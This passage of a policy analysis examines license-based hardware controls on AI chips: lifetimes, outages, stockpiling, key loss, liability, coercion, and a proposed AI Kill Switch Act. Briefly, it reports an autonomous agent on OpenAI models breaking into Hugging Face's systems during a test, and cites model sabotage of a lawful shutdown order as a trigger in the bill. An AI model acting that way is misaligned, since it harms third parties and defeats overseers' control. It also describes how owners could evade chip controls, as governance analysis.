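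A fixed delay also allows more computation every year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If an owner's fleet grew at that rate, an issuer would have to cut a nine-day delay to 3.6 days after one year and to about a day and a half after two to keep the amount of computation after a refusal constant. Better algorithms also let an owner do more with the same computation. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits them for the low operation counts and considers training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

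An issuer could instead set the delay by the size of the fleet. To keep each refused owner below 10^25 further operations, the issuer would have to keep the delay under three days for 100,000 chips, but could allow 29 days for 10,000 chips and about four months for the smuggler's 2,400. Small owners would gain the most, since they are the least likely to have staff on call when a renewal fails. But here too, a large owner could register as several small ones.

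These totals assume that the chip eventually halts. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, RAND's version of licensing instead slows an expired chip to 1% of its performance. At that speed, each year gives the owner the equivalent of about 3.7 days at full speed, or 1.3 × 10^25 operations for 100,000 chips. After two and a half years, the slowed chips would have added as much computation as the nine-day delay.

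### The lengths that researchers have proposed

Published proposals range from half a day to three months:

| Design | Proposed length or interval |
|---|---|
| Petrie's firmware design | 10^15 clock cycles, or 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles a second |
| Petrie's 2025 design, main version | Licenses valid for "days"; one calculation assumes two a day |
| Petrie's 2025 design, blocks that keep a counter | Daily licenses |
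| Petrie's 2025 design, blocks without cryptography | Monthly licenses |
| flexHEG firmware | One month at first, later perhaps three |

These are all illustrations, and none is based on data about how often renewals would fail or how fast an issuer would need to act. The first is a fixed amount of work, so its length in days depends on the clock speed.

For the main version of the 2025 design, Petrie suggests that licenses last for days so that owners have time to restore a broken connection. He also assumes two licenses a day when estimating how many random numbers the blocks will generate over five years. These figures are compatible if licenses overlap. For example, an issuer could renew a three-day license every 12 hours, which would give a tolerance of two and a half days and a delay of three days.

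The monthly figure comes instead from a safeguard Petrie proposes in case someone breaks the cryptography, perhaps with a quantum computer. Some added blocks would rely only on a long shared secret. Each of these blocks holds 10,000 secret bits, and the issuer has a copy. To request a license, the block picks 50 of the bits at random, and the issuer has to supply them. The owner passes the license to the block, and so sees part of the secret each time. Petrie allows for about 100 licenses in five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An owner who knew half the secret would still have to guess about 25 bits to forge a license, which would take about a year at one guess a second.

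Daily licenses would use up the same 100 in a little over three months, so frequent renewal does weaken control for these blocks. Restarts weaken it too, because each one requires a new license. Petrie's estimate assumes that the chips do not restart often. If a chip had both daily and monthly blocks, the daily ones would normally stop it first. The monthly ones could still stop it within about a month if the owner had learned to forge the daily licenses.

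The flexHEG lifetimes apply to firmware, not usage licenses, but the effect is similar. Aarne and Petrie want every device to run the latest rules, so each firmware update has an expiry date, which the device checks against an onboard clock. If the device has no newer version by then, it locks down or falls back to its baseline ruleset. They suggest a lifetime of a month for the earliest versions, so that developers can quickly replace faulty ones, and longer lifetimes, such as three months, once the firmware is stable.

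Without forced expiry, one state could delay an update until its rivals had installed theirs, and for a while it alone would be able to break the new rules. This could happen even if owners sent attestations of the version they were running and faced retaliation for falling behind.

Firmware expiry is a slow way to stop chips in an emergency. If the approvers issued a monthly update that lasted three months, the outage tolerance would be about two months and the stopping delay would be three months. In three months, 100,000 chips could complete three runs of 10^26 operations each. A device could have both a seven-day usage license and three-month firmware, and it would stop when either expired.

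### Why lifetimes might shorten in a crisis

Aarne and Petrie expect that firmware lifetimes may have to shrink again if AI develops so fast that the rules need frequent changes. The same would apply to usage licenses. A three-month delay is useless to an issuer that wants to prevent a dangerous capability that might be weeks away.

Shorter license lifetimes would make ordinary failures more dangerous during a crisis. Cyberattacks or damaged cables would make outages more likely and longer, and a seven-day license renewed daily tolerates an outage of only six days without a reserve or a grace period. Where several states have to agree on each update, they would also have less time to negotiate. If they failed to agree, every device would lock down, unless some of the signers could extend the old version.

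An issuer cannot shorten licenses it has already granted, because an owner who wants to keep computing would discard the shorter replacement. If it switched from three-month to seven-day licenses, it would have to wait up to three months for the change to bind everyone. To be able to act within a week, it would have to start issuing short licenses well before it had any reason to refuse one, and accept the higher risk of outages in those years too.

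### What a power cut does to the license

The formulas assume that the chip stays switched on. In both of Petrie's designs, the chip loses its unspent allowance in a power cut, but one design recovers much better than the other.

After a power cut, a firmware-design chip can start its next stored license. The owner loses only the rest of the old one, which averages half a license if the cut comes at a random moment, or more than three days for the 6.8-day license in the example. Three stored licenses of that length would last 20 days without renewal if the power stayed on, but only three days if it failed once a day.

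In the main version of the 2025 design, stored licenses do not help, because after a restart every block needs a license for a new random number. If the power fails while the issuer is offline, the chip stops at once and stays stopped until the issuer returns, however long the license and grace period were.

How much this matters depends on how many chips restart during an outage. The Llama 3 training run had 419 failures in 54 days. If every failure had forced the operator to switch an eight-GPU machine off and on, an eight-day outage at the issuer would have left about 500 of the 16,384 GPUs, or 3%, without licenses. Enough spares might cover that loss if they were already running and held their own licenses. A power cut to the whole building would stop every chip, and a storm that brings down the power lines may well cut the network too. A backup generator that takes a few seconds to start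 would be too late to save the allowance.

If the chip granted the two-day grace period at every start-up, an owner could restart it every two days and never need a license again. To prevent this, the chip would have to record that it had already used its grace period in secure memory that keeps its contents without power. The main version of the 2025 design does not have such memory.

A small battery is a more promising remedy. Petrie and Aarne suggest one for flexHEG devices, to keep the tamper sensors working when the outside power is off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly considers keeping chips continuously powered so that they can hold records in memory. The same power could preserve the allowance. An owner would gain nothing by removing the battery, since that would only erase running time. The layout would be difficult, because thousands of blocks scattered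 across the chip would need a supply that stayed on when everything around them was off.

Petrie's variant with a counter is another solution, although he proposes it because random number generators are hard to check. Instead of a random number, the block sends its own ID and a count of the licenses it has used. The issuer can predict the next count, so it could sign the next several licenses in advance, and the owner could store them for use after a power cut. Each license permanently sets one bit in the block's memory. Petrie estimates that 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licenses over five years, which leaves fewer than 200 for restarts. However, writing a bit requires a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker who cut off that voltage might keep the count from advancing and reuse an old license.

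Stored licenses would help only if every block on the chip used a counter. Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block so that no single flaw unlocks the chip, but if even one kind required a fresh random number, the chip could not restart without the issuer.

### Reserves and stockpiling

A reserve lets a chip keep running through a longer outage, but it also delays stopping the chip by the same amount. An issuer can accept that delay if it knows how large the reserve is, so the danger is a stockpile it doesn't know about.

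A reserve can build up unintentionally. Suppose the issuer's licenses cover a set amount of work, enough for constant use, but the chips are busy only 70% of the time. After a year, each chip would have about 110 days of unused running time, which the owner could still use after the issuer refused to renew the license.

A determined owner could store up much more running time. An owner with 100,000 chips could collect licenses for all of them and run only half. Each license names its chip, so the owner could not transfer the unused licenses to the busy half. But after a year, the 50,000 idle chips would each have a year of running time stored up, enough in total for about 6 × 10^26 operations. Few companies would leave so much expensive hardware idle, but a state preparing to abandon an agreement might.

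Petrie's remedy is to require attestation that the chips have used their old licenses. The issuer then replaces only what the chips have used, so the reserve never grows beyond the size the issuer chose. The issuer can also readily replace licenses lost in power cuts. A restart permanently destroys the remaining allowance, so a replacement restores an honest owner's reserve without lengthening the longest possible delay.

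The drawback is that a renewal now depends on messages in both directions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a related scheme in which chips regularly send certificates about their work and lose some functions if no confirmation comes back in time. In either case, a fault in the reporting system could stop a chip even though the issuer was online and willing to renew. An issuer could reduce that risk by accepting late reports, as long as the reserve was large enough to cover the wait.

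The 2025 design prevents owners from stockpiling license files, but an owner could still build up an allowance on the chip itself by leaving it idle and requesting more licenses for as long as the power stayed on. A designer could prevent this by capping the allowance at, say, seven days' worth of operations. Once the chip reached the cap, further licenses would have no effect until it had done some work.

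Expiry dates would limit how long an owner could use licenses stored as files. If every license in the reserve became invalid 30 days after the issuer signed it, even an owner who had saved licenses for years could use the chip for at most 30 days plus any grace period after the issuer refused to renew. The chip would need a trustworthy clock, which Petrie and Aarne already require for flexHEG devices. Owners whose chips stood idle would lose unused licenses, as they would with time-based ones.

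## Keeping legitimate work running when renewal fails

A reserve or grace period helps an honest owner only if it lasts longer than the failure. How long a failure lasts and how many chips it affects depend mostly on whether the fault is in a single chip or in something all the chips share.

### Small faults and shared faults

Suppose each chip independently misses a renewal with probability p, and a training run needs all N of its chips. The chance that a missed renewal stalls the run is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 in 100,000, that chance is 9.5% for 10,000 chips and 63% for 100,000.

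| Chips in the run | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

These figures are for one round of renewals. If chips renew daily and p is 1 in 100,000, a 30-day run would stall on about three days with 10,000 chips and on about 19 days with 100,000.

Ordinary faults already interrupt a run on 100,000 of Meta's GPUs about 80 times a day, so the operator would hardly notice one more. A second renewal attempt also makes a lapse much less likely. If a chip first tries to renew with more than a day left on its license, and tries again the next day, both attempts fail about once in 10 billion times. The chance that any of 100,000 chips lapses is then about 1 in 100,000.

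Failed renewals would affect more chips in Petrie's 2025 design, because every block on a chip needs its own license. If each chip had 10,000 blocks and one in 100,000 block licenses failed, 9.5% of chips would be missing at least one license after each round. The chip's controller would have to keep requesting the missing licenses until every block had one.

This assumes the failures are independent. A crashed server or a faulty update can make every chip miss its renewal at once. If that happened once in 100,000 days, each chip would miss no more renewals than before, and the run would stall far less often. But the second attempt would probably fail for the same reason, and the spare chips would lapse too. If the fault was at the issuer, the owner could not rent licensed chips from a competitor either.

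Shared faults also happen much more often than once in 100,000 days, or 274 years. On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for almost two and a half hours because of a problem with a new root certificate, and resumed by switching back to an older root, according to VPNCentral's *Let's Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident* (2026). Certificates it had already issued were unaffected. Existing certificates were also unaffected in November, when Cloudflare had trouble deploying some customers' certificates, according to Cloudflare's *SSL Certificate Provisioning Issue* (2026).

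### When a licensing service gives the wrong answer

The evidence about shared faults comes from other products, so it is only an analogy.

In August 2007, Microsoft's servers began rejecting legitimate copies of Windows. Microsoft's *So what happened?* reports that somebody had accidentally sent unfinished code to the live servers. Staff reversed the change within 30 minutes, which fixed the activation of new copies but not the validation of copies already in use. The company's monitoring did not show that validation was still failing. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Fixes Validation Issue that Withheld Vista Features*, Microsoft found out that evening from customers' calls and forum posts. The failure lasted nearly 20 hours and affected fewer than 12,000 systems.

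Windows was designed to fail open, so computers would have passed validation if the servers had been down, but the servers were running and returning wrong results. The affected computers went into a kind of restricted mode. They lost some visual effects, and Windows Defender removed only the threats it rated severe, but they could still download security updates. An anonymous commenter on Microsoft's post asked why the company hadn't disconnected the servers during the repair, since every copy would then have passed. Disconnecting the license servers would not keep AI chips running if the chips failed closed.

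Microsoft improved its monitoring and planned extra checks on changes to the live servers. The team also ran more than a dozen "fire-drills" over the next three months, according to a news report reposted on the blog Technobash.

An issuer can also cut off honest users by following its own rules. In October 2026 the certificate authority GoDaddy revoked 403,643 certificates. Antipov (2026), in *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Russian for "403,643 certificates in the trash"), attributes the revocations to an error in GoDaddy's documentation and reports that browsers stopped trusting some government websites. Etail Solutions, which lost its certificate, told customers that nobody had compromised it and that this was "purely a compliance issue", according to Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026). If a chip license issuer's rules required it to withhold renewals from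 every chip with defective paperwork, one clerical error could cut off honest users in the same way.

### Expiry dates that nobody meant to enforce

VMware sells software that lets one server run many virtual machines. On 12 August 2008, customers who had installed its latest update could not start virtual machines or move them between servers, and the software reported that the product had expired. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) explains that developers had mistakenly left a time limit active in the released version. VMware aimed to issue an emergency patch that evening and said it was closing the gap in its testing. Redmond Channel Partner's *VMware's Updates Cause Problems, CEO Apologizes* (2008) reports that VMware reissued the whole update on 14 August. The publication could not establish how many customers the error had affected.

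The best-documented case is the failure of the British mobile network O2. At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired inside Ericsson software that managed customers' connections, and the software failed. The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, according to *O2 network outage* (Ofcom, 2019), the UK communications regulator's investigation report. *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (Daffron and Quantrill, 2018) reports that the Ericsson fault affected more than 11 countries.

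O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes but took about 12 hours to find a fix. Ericsson had built the certificate into the software and had not told O2 that it posed a risk, so O2's acceptance tests did not check for it. Ofcom now asks network operators how they manage certificate expiry.

On 9 May 2023, a certificate used by five models of Cisco router expired. Companies use these routers to connect their offices, and Futuriom's *Cisco Viptela Customers Deal with SD-WAN "Time Bomb"* (2023) describes the problem as reportedly widespread. According to Cisco's support document, a router that lost contact with its controller kept passing traffic until a timer ran out. Customers could easily end what was in effect a grace period by accident, because a restarted router could not reconnect. To recover a restarted router, an administrator needed direct access to it and had to set its clock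 back to 5 May. The permanent fix was a software upgrade.

Cisco faced a related problem earlier, when some of its devices had factory-installed certificates that nobody could change and that would soon expire (Cisco, 2021). The company changed its software to accept these certificates regardless of their date, as long as they were genuine.

Nobody wanted the product to stop on that day in any of these cases. A chip-licensing system would have other expiry dates besides the license's own, such as those on the certificates that prove a chip's identity or secure the connection to the issuer. Its designers should list all of them and remove any that serve no purpose. Large companies still miss such dates. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) reports a Microsoft 365 outage on 31 August that, judging by the error messages, came from a certificate nobody had renewed.

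VMware and Cisco both told customers that they could set the clock back as an emergency fix, though VMware warned that this could break databases and mail servers. Owners of chips with time-based licenses would not have this option, because those licenses require a clock that the owner cannot set back. They would have to wait for a fix from the issuer or the manufacturer.

### An offline fallback that failed

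The closest recent parallel is the Xbox outage of July 2026, because the service that failed was itself a licensing service, which checks whether players own the games they try to play. When it began failing on the night of 26 July, many players could not sign in or start games they had bought. The failure also blocked games on disc, although each disc holds its own license so that the game can run offline (Harper, 2026, *Microsoft Vows To Fix Xbox Licensing Glitch After 16-Hour Gaming Outage*). Several days later, Microsoft still did not know why the disc games had been blocked (TechSpot, 2026, *Microsoft still doesn't know why the Xbox outage stopped some physical games*).

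*Xbox CTO pins Xbox Network downtime on external "licensing service"* (Stefan L, 2026) reprints a statement by Xbox's chief technical officer, Scott Van Vliet. Engineers moved traffic to working parts of the system, so some regions recovered hours before others. Van Vliet promised to strengthen the services that sign-in and game launches depend on, and to find out why one failure could "take down this much". Microsoft also promised to fix the disc problem. The public status page had at first shown everything running normally.

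A reserve of chip licenses could also fail as an offline fallback if the software for loading them first tries to contact the issuer. An owner with 20 days of valid licenses in storage might discover this during an outage.

### Which safeguards these failures support

The failures at Microsoft, O2 and Xbox each lasted less than a day. A chip with a nine-day license, renewed daily, would have kept running through any of them. Even Microsoft's wrong answers would have done no harm, since the chip would have tried again the next day with a week of running time left. These failures are good evidence that chips should tolerate outages of several days, but they were all accidents. A deliberate attack on an issuer could cause a longer outage, because the attackers would try to hinder the repair.

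Early renewal also gives owners early warning of a fault, if somebody is watching for it. Microsoft's monitoring did not detect the validation failure and the Xbox status page was wrong, so owners should have their own software raise an alarm at the first missed renewal rather than rely on the issuer to tell them.

If expiry dates are staggered, the first failures give everyone else some warning. VMware's Australian office reported the 2008 problem first because midnight arrived there first. Suppose chips have seven-day licenses, renewed weekly, and a two-day grace period. If all the chips renew on Monday morning, a three-day outage that starts just before then will stop every chip. If renewals are spread evenly over the week, the same outage will stop about one in seven. Licenses for the chips in a single synchronous run should still expire together, so the issuer should stagger expiry by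 cluster or owner. It could introduce changes to its own software the same way, using the new version to renew a small share of chips first.

Spare license servers help when a machine breaks, as the Xbox engineers found. The spares help much less if they run the same faulty software as the servers they replace. Let's Encrypt recovered quickly because it could go back to an older root. A license issuer could similarly keep the last reliable version of its server software running on separate machines.

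Owners also need a way to get licenses without the network. Cisco's restarted routers, for example, could no longer make the connection they needed to download a repair. A courier could bring licenses on a storage device. For the main version of Petrie's design, the courier would first have to take the chips' random numbers to the issuer, and the chips would have to stay powered on until the licenses arrived.

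The Xbox discs are the best argument for rehearsing a renewal failure. An issuer could suspend renewals for one announced day every few months, so that chips had to run on their stored licenses. If something broke, the issuer could resume renewals at once. The first rehearsals should involve only a few chips, none of them doing urgent work.

An issuer also needs to plan for recovery, because a long outage would be followed by a rush of license requests. O2 had to restore service in stages to avoid overloading its network. Petrie's example of a million chips with 1,000 blocks each requires about 23,000 signatures a second in normal operation. If all those chips had halted, they would need a billion licenses at once, and an issuer with no extra capacity would take about 12 hours to sign them. The issuer should therefore have spare capacity and decide in advance whose chips to restart first.

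### Losing the signing keys

Every outage described so far ended with a repair. If an issuer permanently lost its signing keys, the outage might be impossible to fix, because Petrie's 2025 design wires the public key into the chip, where no update can replace it.

Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places, storing the keys in hardware security modules (devices that sign messages without revealing the key), and restricting physical access to those modules. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who stole one key could not unlock every chip. This would also limit the damage from losing a key. If ten equal batches each had their own key, losing one would disable a tenth of the chips.

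Backups make losing the signing key less likely, but each copy is another that could be stolen, and a thief with the key could sign unlimited licenses. Dividing the authority among several signers can reduce the risks of both loss and theft. Suppose five organizations each hold one key, and each has a 1% chance of permanently losing it during the chips' lifetime. If a license needs all five signatures, the chance that the chips become useless is 4.9%, compared with 1% for a single key. If any three signatures are enough, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. As with missed renewals, this holds only if the losses are independent. Five keys stored in the same model of security module could all be lost because of one flaw.

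A manufacturer could also hardwire a second public key into the chip and keep the matching private key offline for emergencies. In Petrie's firmware design, the manufacturer could instead sign new firmware containing a new public key, provided the halted chip could still install it. But anyone who can replace the public key can also take over the licensing, so the manufacturer's firmware-signing key would need protection as strong as the licensing key's.

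### Users for whom a stop is dangerous

The O2 outage also affected some National Health Service trusts and London's transport timetables, according to Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018). Hospitals and emergency services are obvious candidates for special treatment, but other users are harder to foresee. A government listing critical users of office software, for example, would probably not have included a hotel. *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that 15 guests at a German theme-park hotel were injured in November 2026 after a Microsoft outage blocked warnings about chlorine.

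The simplest protection would be to give critical users chips that never need a license, but these are also the chips smugglers would most want to buy. If 1,000 hospitals had 64 exempt chips each, all of them combined in one cluster could perform about 8 × 10^26 operations a year, enough for eight training runs of 10^26 operations each. Anyone is unlikely to collect every hospital's chips, but a tenth of them could complete most of one such run in a year, and the license issuer could never stop those chips from running.

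An emergency license would be a smaller loophole. The issuer could sign a 30-day license for each of the hospital's chips in advance, and the hospital could load it without asking anyone. The hospital would then have to explain why it used the license, and the issuer would replace it only if it accepted the explanation. The same 64,000 chips could then perform at most about 7 × 10^25 extra operations, and only once. The chips would need blocks that accept licenses signed in advance.

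Many hospitals would rent chips from a cloud company or buy a service from another firm that did. Exempting the whole cloud company would free one of the largest chip owners from licensing. Instead, the company could set aside a pool of chips with a larger reserve and move its critical customers there during an outage. If 2,000 chips had 90 days of reserve, an owner who misused them could perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, or 6% of a 10^26-operation run. Inspectors would have to check that the pool served those customers.

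Hospitals already need a way to work without a computer service, because power cuts and broken cables can interrupt it. Licensing adds the possibility that the main and backup providers fail at the same time. A hospital that depends on two cloud companies would be safer if those companies got their licenses from different issuers, or if one of them used chips that slow down rather than stop when a license lapses. But no list of critical users will be complete, so letting all chips keep running through a long renewal outage would protect more people than exempting a few users.

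### Who should pay for a wrongful stop

A mistake by O2's supplier, Ericsson, caused the 2018 outage. O2 gave its customers goodwill credits and planned to seek tens of millions of pounds from Ericsson, according to ITPro's *O2 outage*. Ofcom held that a network operator remains responsible for what it outsources, but closed the case because O2 had taken all appropriate steps.

That arrangement only partly suits chip licensing. O2 could negotiate the terms of its contract with Ericsson. A chip owner would probably have to accept whichever issuer the chip recognized, and might find it difficult to sue if that issuer was a government agency. The licensing scheme would therefore have to include a right to compensation from the start.

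The fairest rule is probably to make whoever could have prevented the stop pay for it. The issuer would be liable for its own outages, the chipmaker would be liable for defective meters or security blocks, and an owner who forgot to load a license would bear the loss. A court could establish the cause by comparing any licenses the issuer had published with the owner's records of its requests.

The sums would be large but insurable. The $36,000 estimate for repeating 4,096 GPU-hours works out to about $9 per GPU-hour. At that rate, halting a million chips for 23 hours, as long as the O2 outage, would cost their owners about $200 million. If this happened once every ten years, an insurance fee of about $20 per chip per year would cover it. These figures leave out losses to the owners' customers, and an injured patient's claim could far exceed the price of the computing.

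Some of the harm is also hard to value in money. A commenter on Microsoft's 2007 post, who described himself as a software developer in Germany, wrote that he had accused his son and his daughter's friend of stealing his license key. Similarly, a cloud company whose chips stopped for lack of a license might lose customers who assumed it had broken the rules. The issuer should have to correct the record publicly as well as pay.

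A license issuer that owed nothing for outages would have little financial reason to maintain spare servers or rehearse for failures. But if it had to pay for every refusal that later proved mistaken, it might renew doubtful licenses, including some held by smugglers. One compromise is to make the issuer compensate the license holder automatically whenever it fails to answer a valid request in time, but compensate for a mistaken refusal only if it was careless. The issuer could then save money by passing off an outage as a refusal, so it should also have to sign each refusal and give its reasons when it makes the decision.

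## Checking what an issuer could do by refusing renewals

An issuer that can stop a smuggler's chips by refusing to renew their licenses can stop anyone else's chips the same way. It therefore has power over owners who have broken no rules, and could use it to demand things unrelated to chips.

### How a refusal becomes pressure

A government that wants to close a data center today has to send people, such as an official with a court order or police to cut the power, and any of them can object or delay. A license issuer only has to leave a renewal request unanswered. Because each license names its chip, the issuer can refuse one owner and keep renewing everybody else's licenses.

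The issuer can also refuse renewals and deny it. How well this works depends on how many chips it cuts off. Suppose ordinary faults make one chip in 100,000 miss its daily renewal. An owner of 100,000 chips would expect about one missed renewal a day, and would see ten or more in a day by chance only about once in nine million days. If the issuer secretly withheld ten licenses a day, the owner would soon become suspicious, provided that other owners shared their own figures. Withholding two a day would be harder to notice at first but would do little harm, since faults of all kinds already interrupt a training run of that size far more often. Cutting off all the chips at once is easier to disguise because the owner has only a single event to judge from. The issuer could say that the owner's paperwork was defective and take a month to look into it.

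Often the issuer would not need to refuse at all, because the owner would give in first. Say the chips are worth v dollars a day to their owner, keep a fraction f of that value after a lapse, and can run for A more days on the licenses they already hold. If the owner needs T days to get the refusal reversed or to find other chips, the refusal costs the owner:

v × (1 − f) × (T − A)

The loss is zero if A is at least as long as T. If an owner thinks the issuer will carry out its threat with probability q, the owner expects to save money by giving in whenever the demand costs less than q times the loss.

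At the earlier estimate of $9 per GPU-hour, the use of 100,000 chips is worth about $21.6 million a day. The table shows what a refusal would cost their owner if the dispute lasted 30 days. The restricted-mode row assumes that 70% of the company's computing is approved work that can continue without a license.

| Response to a lapse | No running time left | 8 days left | 30 days left |
|---|---|---|---|
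| Halting | $648 million | $475 million | 0 |
| Throttling to 10% speed | $583 million | $428 million | 0 |
| Restricted mode | $194 million | $143 million | 0 |
| Logging only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If its chips have eight days of running time and then halt, a company that expected only a one-in-ten chance of refusal would still do better to accept a demand costing $40 million. These figures don't include losses from customers who leave permanently.

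Throttling chips to 10% barely weakens an issuer's threat to refuse renewals, and may not weaken it at all for a live service that becomes too slow to use. Restricted mode protects a company that mostly runs approved models, but a company that mostly trains new ones would be almost as exposed as if its chips halted.

Logging removes the immediate threat, but an issuer could withhold renewals from many owners, let their chips keep running, and later choose which owners to prosecute for unlicensed use. It would have to do this in court, where an owner could show that it had asked for a license. Aarne and Petrie argue that verification adds little to a government's power to restrict people, partly because a chip's owner can refuse an illegal demand for evidence.

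The length of a license limits how long an owner can hold out after the issuer refuses to renew it. The owner will have at least the outage tolerance left, which is the time a chip can keep running when the renewal server fails. If a chip renews a one-day license every day and has no reserve, the issuer can make a new demand each day, and the owner has only a day to respond. If licenses limit the amount of work instead of time, an owner could hold out longer by saving them for its most valuable work.

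### A government and a company

Suppose a government agency issues the licenses and wants a cloud company to hand over a customer's records, or to stop serving a newspaper. If the agency issued an ordinary order, the company could ask a court to suspend it and, if the court agreed, carry on as before. If the agency instead refused to renew the company's licenses, suspending the refusal would not restart the chips. The court would have to order the agency to sign new licenses, and the chips would stay off until the agency complied.

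Small owners would be in an even weaker position. An owner of 64 chips would lose only about $14,000 a day, but its legal fees would not be proportionately lower than those of a company with 100,000 chips. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government that licensed individual devices would gain "substantially more power over individual users" and could abuse that power.

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an essay in an Oxford journal of international affairs, Vipra expects the abuse to develop gradually through function creep, the spread of a technology beyond its original purpose. She gives the example of facial recognition, which police may acquire to find missing children and soon use for mass surveillance. She argues that a government that favored certain companies could use controls on chips against the ordinary business of their competitors. The facial recognition example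 shows that function creep is possible, but not how likely it would be for chips that only a few thousand organizations own.

The closest real case so far involves AI models running as a cloud service. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline the same day, having released Fable widely only that week, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company said the directive did not specify the national security concerns. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said this should happen through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

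The government did not need a switch in any chip to interrupt the service, because Anthropic obeyed its directive. But the case shows how quickly an official demand can interrupt a service, and how little explanation may come with it. A directive at least gives the company a document it can publish and dispute, which it might not have had if the same officials had let its chip licenses lapse.

### The bill on shutting down AI models

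Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, thinks the June episode shows the need for clearer powers. In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) writes that the government had to improvise with a "blunt trade instrument" that gave it no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The bill he introduced on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would create such options. It covers AI models and the companies that run them, and would not require chips to check for a license.

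The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to cut off a user, stop the model from answering, or shut it down. Officials writing the detailed rules would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling. An emergency order would then work as follows:

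1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Examples are unintended conduct by the model that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. The Secretary orders a response proportionate to the incident.
3. The company carries out the order, and tells its users about it as far as practicable. The Secretary reports the reasons to Congress.
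4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to decide, and failing to decide counts as a rejection.
5. The company has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

A company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, which happens to be close to the daily value of the 100,000 chips in the example above. But a company that thought the order unlawful could risk the penalty and keep its model running while it contested the order, which it could not do if its chips had halted.

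The bill would give owners protections that an issuer's power to refuse renewals would not, by itself, provide: a defined trigger, a written order, a report to Congress and access to a court. It is weakest at the fourth step, where the Secretary can reject a request by ignoring it. An issuer of chip licenses could refuse any renewal the same way.

As of late November, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it in January, when he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus.

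The bill might not have applied to a breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it. An autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents within structured testing. Lawyers could argue about whether that exclusion still applies when a breach starts in a test but spreads outside it.

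### A state and the chips it has exported

A state that exports chips can already put pressure on its customers by refusing to sell them more. Licenses would extend that pressure to chips they have already bought. If a country replaces a fifth of its AI chips each year, an export ban would leave it with about 80% of them after a year. If its chips halted when their licenses lapsed, a refusal to renew would leave it with no working chips after nine days. The refusal would also be cheaper for the exporting state, at least at first, because its chipmakers would already have been paid.

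In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro illustrates the intended use with an Indian technology company that loses the licenses for 10,000 NVIDIA GPUs after reselling them to a Chinese firm. But the US government could also disable the Indian company's chips during a tariff dispute with India, even if the company had resold none. Castro expects even close US allies to find this hard to accept. He notes that American officials object when other countries have similar powers, and have warned that China might remotely disable cars on US roads and cranes in US ports.

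In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman calls the combination of tracking and remote disabling an "enormous transfer of power" to the United States. He applies the concept of weaponized interdependence, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use to describe a state coercing others through its control of a hub in an economic network. The hub here is chip design, since by his figures NVIDIA has 70% to 95% of the world market for AI chip designs.

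He also recounts a dispute over rumors that the F-35, an American fighter jet that many US allies fly, contained a secret kill switch. Farrell and Newman's sources told them it had none, but a former US defense official said the jet relies on maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that flow through the United States, which can block them. This dependence resembles a usage license more closely than a kill switch would, because the supplier only has to stop providing something the jet regularly needs, rather than send it a command.

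China has raised the same suspicion about AI chips. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA and demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for Chinese data centers to comply with US export controls. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the supposed backdoor could work as a remote kill switch. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, responded with the statement against kill switches discussed earlier. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes the statement as an effort to reassure both regulators and the public. Reber denied that any NVIDIA chip had such a feature. As a warning, he cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government project for an encryption chip that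 officials could unlock.

The H20 dispute shows that a buyer may treat remote disabling as a threat before anybody has used it, although an accusation and a denial from two interested parties do not establish whether the chip had a backdoor. NVIDIA could deny that the feature existed, but a company selling licensed chips would have to describe it in the product documentation.

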